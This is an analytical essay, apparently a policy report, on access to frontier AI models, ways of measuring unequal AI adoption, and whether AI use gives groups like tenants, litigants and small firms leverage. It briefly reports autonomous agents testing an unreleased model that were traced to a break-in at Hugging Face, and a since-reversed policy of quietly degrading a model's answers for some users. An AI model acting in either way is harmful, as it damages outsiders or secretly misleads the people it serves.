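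A model can affect outsiders who have never heard of it. According to Nolan, OpenAI's security researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, back to early May, when autonomous agents were evaluating an unreleased model. Hugging Face could hardly have prepared for a secret model.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing, and that it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to develop later ones. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, what it calls employee-like access. This puts a few people from civil society in the top row for the first time. But their access is for finding dangers, and it doesn't help a charity that wants to use the model for its own work.

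The August framework could even give government officials more access to a new model than most of the developer's own employees. If employees have only limited access during a review, officials might be using the model for up to 30 days while most of the people who built it can't.

### Time to repair

The main argument for restricting a model is that broad access would include criminals. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while defenders were still repairing them.

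A delay helps more when the partners repair flaws quickly. Suppose they find 10,000 flaws at once and fix 100 a day. After 60 days, 4,000 remain for attackers to find. If they fix only 20 a day, 8,800 remain and the delay has achieved little. Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now harder than finding them. An assessor judging a restriction should therefore ask how many flaws the partners have repaired, which developers have less reason to advertise than the number found.

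The delay is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. This is plausible because open models lag only briefly behind frontier models.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers were using cheap open models or buying illegally resold access to other models.

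Both sides can cite this evidence. It shows that criminals take up AI quickly once they can get it, some of them through other people's accounts, and that restricting the strongest model doesn't stop attacks that a weaker one can carry out. Releasing Mythos publicly might have made the autumn much worse, but nobody can measure how many attacks, if any, the restriction prevented.

The argument supports restricting only dangerous abilities. If safeguards can block hacking without blocking harmless uses, it can't justify denying a tenants' union a model that would help it read planning applications. Fable shows that developers can do this fairly well, though the safeguards also catch some harmless questions and determined users may find ways around them. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make safeguards perfect. So the case for restricting a whole model is strongest when the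 model is new and its developer hasn't yet built adequate safeguards, as with Mythos Preview in April.

### Who guards the gate

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the consent of a handful of companies to work with the best systems. His example is a 2026 Anthropic policy that could quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticises the company for thinking it had the right to impose it.

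The episode also shows that the register could have listed a customer as having full access while the customer was unknowingly receiving a worse model. An assessor who relies on developers' lists should occasionally run the same test questions through several customers' accounts and compare the answers.

Letting a government decide raises other problems. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, compares security agencies' review of AI models with the American government's treatment of encryption as a weapon, starting in the 1970s. For decades the government tried to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its ability to spy on them. The comparison is only partly fair, since encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that finds software flaws can be used to harm others. Still, it is a good reason to worry about secret criteria. If officials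 turned down a civil liberties group, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were worried about hacking or about the group.

Restrictions can also protect the companies that help to write them. Some smaller AI developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models to unreviewed open ones. Others pointed out that open developers would face fewer obstacles by avoiding the review. Both effects could occur together, so that open models arrive sooner but banks and hospitals refuse to buy them.

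People outside the United States have the weakest claim. Glasswing's second group came from more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world, although Anthropic says it wants to go much further. The June order excluded people by nationality, regardless of where they lived or what they did. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so a foreign newspaper has less chance than an American one of changing the rules. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, made a more nationalistic objection in July, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American models. He wrote that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules, and that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down.

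### Open, safe and still in charge

People who argue about access tend to want either published weights or careful vetting, but some critics think neither would make the largest companies less powerful. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even very open AI doesn't by itself weaken those companies, because they still control most of the computing power and data, and the tools that developers use. Vetting has the same limit, because a developer that admits 10,000 organisations instead of 200 still owns the model, sets the price and can change its mind about who gets access.

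This argument is persuasive about who controls the industry, but it understates how an open model can give a particular group some independence even if the structure of the market stays the same. The newspaper with leaked invoices can analyse them with a downloaded model without sending them to anybody, and the developer can't stop it. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, describes practical projects in which openness gives people more agency over AI.

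Konwinski's proposal addresses ownership more directly. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons where independent scientists would have the best models and enough computing power to do serious work. He admits that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would mostly help researchers, at least at first, but they could study the strongest systems without joining the companies that sell them.

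### Letting more people in

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the clearest claim to a restricted model. Some of them maintain code that millions of people run, so they meet Anthropic's criterion even without a company's backing. They may find the security requirements harder to meet, since a volunteer with a laptop can't guard a powerful model the way a bank can. Anthropic has promised to prioritise maintainers and safety testers in later rounds, and has committed to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. The model's developer could also run it on a maintainer's code and send back the results with suggested repairs, without giving the maintainer access to the model.

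In November 2026, most watchdogs, such as newspapers and civil liberties groups, could do their ordinary work with Fable 5.2. Special access would matter to them when a developer withholds a whole model from the public, as Anthropic did in April and OpenAI did in June. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing strategic abilities with journalists, legislators from more than one party and civil society groups, and this advice applies best to those periods. A developer could reserve, say, one in ten access places for such groups and let an independent panel choose who gets them, while keeping safeguards against hacking switched on.

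Watchdogs also need to know what companies and governments are doing with models that nobody else has. At present this depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic, for example, invited its embedded evaluators voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of a federal law, which could stop a company from dismissing them when their findings became inconvenient. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its decisions.

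Any of these arrangements would be more valuable to the people admitted if they were given notice before losing access, written reasons and the right to an independent appeal. Without those protections, a newspaper that investigates the government or the developer has to consider whether it will lose access to the model because of its next story.

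## Measuring who uses AI, and how much

Since 9 November 2026, a tenants' union in any country where Anthropic sells access has been allowed to use Claude Fable 5.2. The union may still not use it, because somebody there needs an internet connection, some practice and a reason to start. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), Microsoft's researchers trace the gap between rich and poor countries to unequal internet access, basic digital skills and electricity. An access register would not record any of these factors.

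An assessor also has to measure how much each person uses AI, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a programmer who runs twenty agents overnight each count as one user.

### Counting users and comparing places

The simplest measure is the share of a group that uses AI at all:

share using AI = members who used AI in the period ÷ all members

If 12 of a city's 40 tenants' unions used AI last month, the share is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%.

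The *usage index* comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) defines it as

usage index = a place's share of all use ÷ its share of working-age people

A town with 5% of a country's working-age people and 4% of its Claude conversations has an index of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so its people use Claude 20% less than average. Denmark's index in November 2025 was 2.1, about twice the world average. Because the index is relative, it can fall in a town whose people are using AI more, if everyone else's use grows faster.

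The *Gini coefficient* describes how unequal a whole set of people or places is. It is 0 if all of them use the same amount and close to 1 if one of them accounts for nearly everything. For n places,

Gini = sum of the differences between every pair ÷ (n² × average use)

Suppose four towns of equal size average 1, 1, 2 and 4 conversations per person. The differences between the six pairs of towns are 0, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 10. Average use is 2, so the Gini coefficient is 10 ÷ (4² × 2) = 0.31.

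Averaging AI use across a town hides the differences between its residents. One software company might account for most of the town's use while thousands of people never use AI. Both the usage index and the Gini coefficient can therefore make AI use look evenly spread when only a small group in each place uses it.

### People and countries

The broadest series is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies and uses anonymised data that Microsoft collects, adjusted for people who have no device or mainly use a phone. Microsoft published the figures for 2025 (Microsoft, 2026) and for the first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The second-quarter figures are from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

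| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and by 24% in the South, which started from a lower base.

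The United States ranked 21st in the second quarter, at 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1% according to IT之家 and 73.3% according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The higher figure is probably right, since 70.1% was also the previous quarter's figure.

Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, well above Microsoft's 33%. The two figures cover different age groups and may define use differently, so an assessor should track change within one series rather than between the two.

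Claude use is much more uneven. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic gave Singapore a usage index of 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Income explains a lot of this gap. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per head tended to have a usage index 0.7% higher.

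A country's total use can be misleading because it depends on population. India had the second-largest share of global Claude use in November 2025, at 5.8% according to Anthropic, but its use per person was far below average.

The newest country comparison, from February 2026, shows slightly more concentration. Anthropic (2026) adds up every country's use per person and finds that the top 20 countries' share of that total rose from 45% to 48%. If 150 countries all used Claude equally, any 20 would have 13%. An outside summary, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), puts the Gini coefficient for countries at 0.50, up from 0.46.

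### American states

Within the United States, use of Claude has become more even. On the same per-person basis, the top five states' share fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. Equal use would put their share at about 10%. The Gini coefficient for states fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025, and Business Data Solutions reports 0.29 for February 2026.

The September 2025 report ranked the District of Columbia highest, with an index of 3.82, followed by Utah with 3.78. Occupation seems to matter more than income. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states.

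In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that states could reach equal use per person in two to five years, but by March it had changthis to five to nine. Both estimates hold only if every state keeps moving towards the average at the recent pace, and the first was based on only three months of change. Chance can also make convergence look faster than it is. If a state's figure was unusually low in August because of which conversations were sampled, it will probably be closer to average in November even if nobody there has changed their habits. When Anthropic adjusted for this, it got the five-year end of its January range.

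Even if AI use were equal across states, it could be unequal within them. Utah's average, for example, combines use by law firms and tenants' unions, so it doesn't show how much each uses AI.

### Whose work AI speeds up

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper from July 2026, measures how the time saved by AI is distributed across occupations within countries. Fan and Nguyen matched each Claude conversation in a sample from over 100 countries to the occupation that normally does that kind of task, and estimated how much time AI saved. They ranked nine groups of occupations by pay and compared each group's share of the time saved with its share of jobs. Their *AI concentration index* is 0 if the time savings are proportional to employment, and approaches 1 as they shift to a small, well-paid group.

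In February 2026 the index was 0.49 for the United States, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. Professionals made up 23% of American workers and received 84% of the time savings, while technicians and the six lowest-paid groups together made up 65% and received 11%. Between November and February the index fell in 53 of 110 countries, which means the savings became less concentrated there. It had fallen in 32 of 108 countries in the previous three months.

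The figures for poor countries are less reliable than they look because Anthropic, to protect privacy, withholds any task that too few people in a country have asked about. Where Claude has few users, this could remove most of the unusual tasks and leave common ones such as programming. About 29% of conversations had no usable task label at country level, compared with 3% in the worldwide data. Fan and Nguyen assume that the missing conversations resemble the rest. If the missing conversations are different, Tanzania's 0.98 may be too high, and some of the recent fall elsewhere may be due to more tasks passing the privacy threshold.

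The data also describe the task rather than the person, so a Tanzanian farmer who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula could count as a professional. The time savings are Claude's own estimates, and nobody has timed the work with and without AI.

### What one company's data can't show

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the series leaves out one of the world's largest groups of AI users. Someone who switches from Claude to ChatGPT appears in the data to have stopped using AI. Claude's users have also included an unusually large number of software engineers, and Fan and Nguyen warn that the apparent spread to other occupations could partly reflect Anthropic winning a broader set of customers.

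Their paper also excludes businesses that use Claude through its API. They think including these businesses would make use look more concentrated, because about half of API traffic is computing and mathematical work.

Anthropic has also begun running a survey, limited to its own users. About 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the public. It also can't show why other people don't use AI, because it didn't include them.

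Web-traffic data are a useful check because they can cover several companies' chatbots at once. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses them to compare countries and demographic groups. But these data leave out people who use AI inside other software, and an agent that works for eight hours may need only one website visit.

### Large firms and small firms

Official surveys are better for firms, because statistical offices choose a sample of all businesses instead of starting from one company's customers. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten workers every year. In 2025 about 20% of them used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024:

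| Size of EU firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10 to 49 workers) | 11% | 17% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 21% | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 41% | 55% |

In this table, the gap in AI adoption between large and small firms grew from 30 percentage points to 38. But adoption grew by about half among small firms and by about a third among large ones, so the ratio of large firms' adoption rate to small firms' fell from 3.7 to 3.2. The OECD's figures for 2025 are similar, with 52% of large firms and 17% of small ones using AI.

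Part of the difference arises because a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI, and a big firm has more parts. Suppose every department has a 10% chance of using AI, independently of the others. A firm with one department has a 10% chance of counting as a user, while a firm with ten has a 65% chance, even though their workers are equally likely to have AI. To compare the ten-person building firm with a national contractor, an assessor needs the share of workers who use AI in each.

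Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. Most of the increase was probably due to the new question, and an assessor who missed the change would mistake it for rapid growth in adoption.

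### Charities, newsrooms, unions and councils

Civil society's use of AI is much harder to measure with these data. Microsoft's series divides users by country, and Anthropic's by place and kind of task. Neither has a category for civil society, so both combine a newspaper, a tenants' union and a bank in the same city into one average. Eurostat's business survey excludes public administration and membership organisations such as unions. It includes newspapers with at least ten workers, but groups them with other publishers.

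Separate surveys fill some of the gap, mostly with British data. The *Charity Digital Skills Report* found that 76% of the British charities that responded in 2025 were using AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Charities chose whether to take part in this online survey, and those interested in technology were probably more likely to do so. The Reuters Institute's *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* (2025) surveyed 1,004 journalists, of whom 56% used AI for work at least once a week. In a 2025 survey by the Local Government Association, 95% of the English councils that replied were using AI or exploring it, a figure that combines councils using AI every day with those that had only begun to discuss it.

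Unions often survey their members about AI at work, but these surveys measure how employers use it, not whether the unions themselves use it to read contracts or prepare for negotiations.

These surveys suggest that many charities and journalists use AI. They can't show whether civil society is keeping up with companies and governments, because they cover different groups with different questions and don't measure how much AI each organisation uses. Almost no data exists on how much AI civil society uses. Developers could fill part of this gap with little effort. Those that give charities a discount already know which customers are charities, so they could publish the group's total use every few months.

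### Twenty dollars a month and $2,400 a day

By July 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and more than 50 million of them, about one in 18, paid, according to Axios. Axios also reports that the most common use of chatbots among Americans is looking up information, and that far fewer people run coding agents.

Paying users also differ in how much they use AI. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that a typical "power user" uses about seven times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Among the 70 or so countries that use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much per person as others. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending heavier use, but it also has the best data on ChatGPT use.

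The difference is far larger when the comparison includes people who build AI. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 22 working days, that comes to $52,800 a month, which is 2,640 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription and 264 times the price of a $200 one.

Neither number measures how many times more AI the researcher uses. The *list price* is what an outside customer would pay for the same work through the API, which is more than it costs OpenAI to run its own models. A subscription is a flat fee, and the subscriber may use much more or much less than the fee would buy at list prices. The researcher uses 26 times as much AI as a subscriber on a $200 plan who runs $2,000 of it a month at list prices, and 2,640 times as much as one who runs $20. A fair comparison needs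 both people's use at list prices, and developers don't usually publish that for subscribers.

Anthropic's staff are also heavy users. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees were struggling to keep up with the results, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

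Human attention therefore limits how much anyone gains from running more AI, at least while people still check the work. How much extra AI helps also depends on the job. Processing the tenants' union's forty thousand filings with Fable 5.2 would cost $3,200, which is what the OpenAI researcher uses in a day and a third. After that, a hundred times the budget would add little. A bigger budget matters more in a contest such as a long lawsuit, where the landlord's side can keep searching for new arguments.

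Heavier use can also reflect different work. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. A newspaper that uses fewer tokens than a software company may therefore not be short of AI, unless it has invoices it wants to search and can't afford to.

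### How adoption can rise while the gap widens

Suppose a town has 100 people, and measure everybody's monthly use at list prices:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't use AI | 80 | 60 |
| Light users | 18, at $10 each | 38, at $20 each |
| Heavy users | 2, at $500 each | 2, at $5,000 each |
| Share using AI | 20% | 40% |
| Heavy user's use ÷ light user's use | 50 | 250 |
| Heavy users' share of all use | 85% | 93% |
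| Gini coefficient | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adoption has doubled, which would be the headline, and light users have also doubled their use. But each heavy user now uses AI 250 times as much as a light user, up from 50 times.

The Gini coefficient barely reflects this gap, because the 20 new users lower it, the two heavy users raise it, and the effects nearly cancel. It was also already so close to 1 that it had little room to rise. An assessor should therefore compare the median user with the heaviest 1% of users, and also record that 1%'s share of all use.

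Something similar may be happening worldwide, though the evidence is indirect. Microsoft's figures imply that the share of people using AI grew by about a quarter between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world's computers could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year. If customers used all of that capacity, the number of tokens used per person using AI grew by a factor of roughly two and a half to three in about a year. Most of the growth in AI use would then come from people using it more, not from new users.

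We can't tell from that average who is using the extra tokens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, so some of the growth is broad. But agents seem to account for a lot of the growth. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the credits customers spend on agent features at GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, have more than doubled. The number of Microsoft Copilot customers using credits also grew by more than 75% over the quarter to September. These figures are for different products, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the growth per customer.

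Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. If that continues, developers will have to raise prices, tighten limits or turn customers away. A large company could pay more, while a charity on a free plan might get a weaker model or fewer questions a day. The adoption figures wouldn't change, because both would still count as users.

To detect this, an assessor would need the distribution of tokens per user in each recipient group, including the developer's own staff. Tokens from small and large models aren't equivalent, so it would help to value them all at the list prices of one fixed date. Otherwise a price cut could look like a fall in use. OpenAI publishes data on its individual plans, from free to Pro, but the data leave out business customers and its own researchers. Each big developer could supply most of what an assessor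 needs in a single quarterly table, showing the median and the heaviest 1% for individuals, small firms, large firms, charities, governments and its own staff.

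## Checking whether use gives people leverage

To check whether AI use gives a group leverage, an assessor has to look at the more powerful party it deals with and ask whether AI has changed what the group can win from that party, refuse it, or find out about it. A table of tokens per user could show that the tenants' union had all forty thousand filings read, but not whether the landlord then fixed the boilers.

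The union wins something if the boilers get fixed. The ten-person building firm can refuse something if it turns down a big contractor's terms and stays in business. The newspaper finds something out if it can name the minister's relatives who were paid. Landlords sometimes fix boilers anyway, so the comparison is always with what would have happened without AI.

Saving time benefits a person but doesn't by itself give them leverage. If AI cuts a tenants' union secretary's letter-writing from ten hours a week to two, the secretary is better off, but the union has no more leverage over the landlord. That changes only if somebody uses the eight spare hours, for example to sign up more tenants. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of AI and human rights in the EU, argues that the benefits of AI can spread widely while decisions and profits stay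 with a few companies. Surveys of hours saved would not show whether this is happening.

### Suing without a lawyer

American courts keep unusually good records of what happens when ordinary people take on stronger opponents. People who represent themselves, known as *pro se* litigants, did badly long before chatbots. From 1998 to 2017, pro se plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96% of the time, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

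Many more people now sue without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined over 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoner cases. The share brought by people representing themselves (pro se plaintiffs) stayed around 11% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. They filed about 39,000 cases that year, twice the earlier average. The rise was concentrated in case types where writing a clear account of the facts is most of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Patent cases saw almost no rise.

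AI probably caused a good part of the rise, though Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved a causal link. Everyone got chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes, including household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. Debt is a weak explanation for these figures, because people who fall behind on debts mostly end up as defendants, and the number of pro se defendants fell. Weaker enforcement may explain some of the jump in 2025, but the pro se share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

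More lawsuits aren't more leverage unless the plaintiffs get something. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the text of 12,842 pro se complaints: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court form, those with strong signs of AI cited more law than the others. They also did worse:

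| Free-form complaints since ChatGPT's release | Strong signs of AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI column contains only 47 judgments, and plaintiffs won three of them, which is too few to draw any conclusion from the difference in wins. The difference in dismissals is harder to attribute to chance. Cohen-Sasson describes the result as access to drafting without access to remedies.

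The success rate can fall even if AI harms nobody's case. Suppose 100 people sue without AI and 8 win. AI then brings in 100 more people with weaker cases, and 4 of them win. The success rate drops from 8% to 6%, but the first group does as well as before and four people win who wouldn't otherwise have sued. Cohen-Sasson similarly points out that if filings double and the win rate holds steady, twice as many people win. To separate AI's effect on people's results from its effect on who sues, a court could offer AI help to a random half of the people who ask its self-help desk for advice, and compare what each half gets.

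Georgetown Law points out that, in Shah and Levy's data, pro se litigants lost 6% less often and settled 3% more often than before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of the cases, and Levy told MLex that it is still very rare for a pro se litigant to win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). The settlements deserve more attention than the wins, because a company that settles has decided that paying will cost it less than fighting the case.

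Fighting pro se suits has become more expensive. By the spring of 2025, each pro se case produced 23 entries in the court's records within 180 days, up from 17 before AI. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose 158%. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies are dealing with a wave of such suits, many citing cases that don't exist. The added expense may not win plaintiffs any concessions, though, because a court can dismiss a suit full of invented cases or fine the person who filed it.

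The people gaining this ability aren't mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT came out. But first-time plaintiffs were more common among the AI-flagged complaints than among the rest.

All these figures depend on detecting AI in legal writing, which is hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the chatbots, so it rarely raises false alarms, but it may have missed many complaints written with AI. Using a more careful method, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI in over a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. State and local courts matter more to tenants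 because they hear most evictions and over 90% of all civil cases. Their rules are also simpler, so an AI-drafted complaint might get further there.

### Appealing to an insurer

Health insurance appeals look like a better opportunity, because people who appeal often win and many never try. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 privately insured American adults. In the past year, 21% had been refused cover for themselves or a relative, and only about half of those appealed. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of cases in 2025 where insurers refused to approve treatment in advance. Patients who appealed won roughly half the time, and in some plans nine times out of ten.

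Out of 1,000 such adults, about 210 have a refusal, 105 appeal and perhaps 50 win. If AI persuaded the other 105 to appeal and only a third of them won, another 35 people would get their treatment paid for. This would be leverage, because the insurer would have to pay for something it had refused. Potter thinks most people don't know they can appeal, and any chatbot can tell them that.

Success rates on appeal can't show on their own whether using AI gives people leverage. In New York, the share of appeals that overturned a health insurer's refusal rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to a study in the medical journal *JAMA* reported by Healthcare Dive. Patients may have argued better, or insurers may have refused more claims that they should have paid. A better measure is the share of all refusals, including those never appealed, that patients get reversed.

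Insurers use AI too. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could search their records for patients who are expensive to treat and unlikely to appeal. If they did, the success rate of appeals might look high while insurers saved money on the patients who didn't appeal.

### Small firms

The best experiment on small firms comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues recruited 640 owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. They gave a random half access through WhatsApp to a business adviser built on GPT-4, and gave the other half ordinary training guides. They then tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

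On average, the researchers couldn't detect any effect. But businesses that had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, struggling owners were more likely to take generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger ones picked out the suggestions that suited their business.

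GPT-4 is very old, and a current model might advise a shop with thin margins against cutting its prices. The experiment also compared small businesses only with each other. Still, an assessor who looked only at the average would have concluded that GPT-4 had no effect, even though some owners had lost money they could hardly spare. A firm with less money is also less able to refuse a supplier's bad terms. Outcome studies should therefore report results separately for those who started out weak.

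Software is the industry where small firms ought to gain most, because AI now does so much of the programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and added up the effects of three generations of tools. Developers with all three produced:

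- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved bundles of changes
- 1.5 times as many projects worked on
- 1.3 times as many releases, which are finished versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers by *weak links*. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code can't replace that work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is low. With that figure, and if code and human effort count equally, the output of one stage is

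(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both start at 1. Tripling the code raises output by 24%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

Releasing an app also doesn't mean that people will use it. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps never found even a modest audience. This doesn't settle who gained, because small firms could still have taken users from large ones within an unchanged total. But it does show that easier programming hasn't yet made it easier to get noticed, and the companies that run the marketplaces have a lot of control over which apps do. An assessor should measure small firms' share of sales and how many new firms survive for two years, and ignore the number of apps.

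### Newspapers and unions

Watchdogs mostly gain leverage by finding things out. In *Missing in Chicago*, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2024, two small non-profit newsrooms, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, investigated how Chicago's police handled missing-person cases. The Invisible Institute trained a machine-learning tool to search thousands of police misconduct files and found 54 complaints about missing-person cases that the police had filed under other headings. Reading every file by hand would have taken far longer.

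The journalists could do this only because they already had the files, which became public after a long court fight. AI makes records more useful to whoever holds them, but does little for a newspaper whose request for them is refused. An assessor should also follow each investigation past publication and record whether anybody resigned, repaid money or changed a rule.

Unions get most of their leverage from being able to stop work. In 2023, American film and television writers won limits on studios' use of AI, including a rule that no studio can make a writer use it. They won by striking for 148 days, and using AI tools had little to do with it. AI could help a union in smaller ways, such as working out what an employer's pay offer would cost or finding promises in old contracts that the employer broke. To test whether these uses help, a national union could give the tools to some of its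 branches a year before the others and compare their settlements.

Employers may gain more from AI than unions do. Marciniak points out that employers can use it to monitor staff and set harder targets, often with software that neither they nor the workers can fully inspect. Productivity gains may lead to higher wages, shorter hours, bigger profits or fewer jobs, depending partly on whether workers can bargain over how their employer uses AI.

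### What the Pentagon gets

The same tools help powerful organisations. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. More than 1.3 million of the department's staff had used GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, in the five months since the platform launched. The department says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, but it hasn't said which tasks or how it measured them.

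These figures don't show that the Pentagon needs fewer people. A clerk who uses AI to finish a report faster is still doing the job, and a soldier with a chatbot can still refuse an order. The better measure is how many people have to cooperate before an operation can go ahead, because automation weakens ordinary people's leverage over a government mainly by reducing that number.

The agreements are better evidence about the companies' leverage. Axios reported that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and insisted on banning mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and signed with its competitors. If only one company had been able to supply such models, its refusal might have forced the government to negotiate. Because capability had spread to several rivals, the government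 could go elsewhere, which weakened a check on the state.

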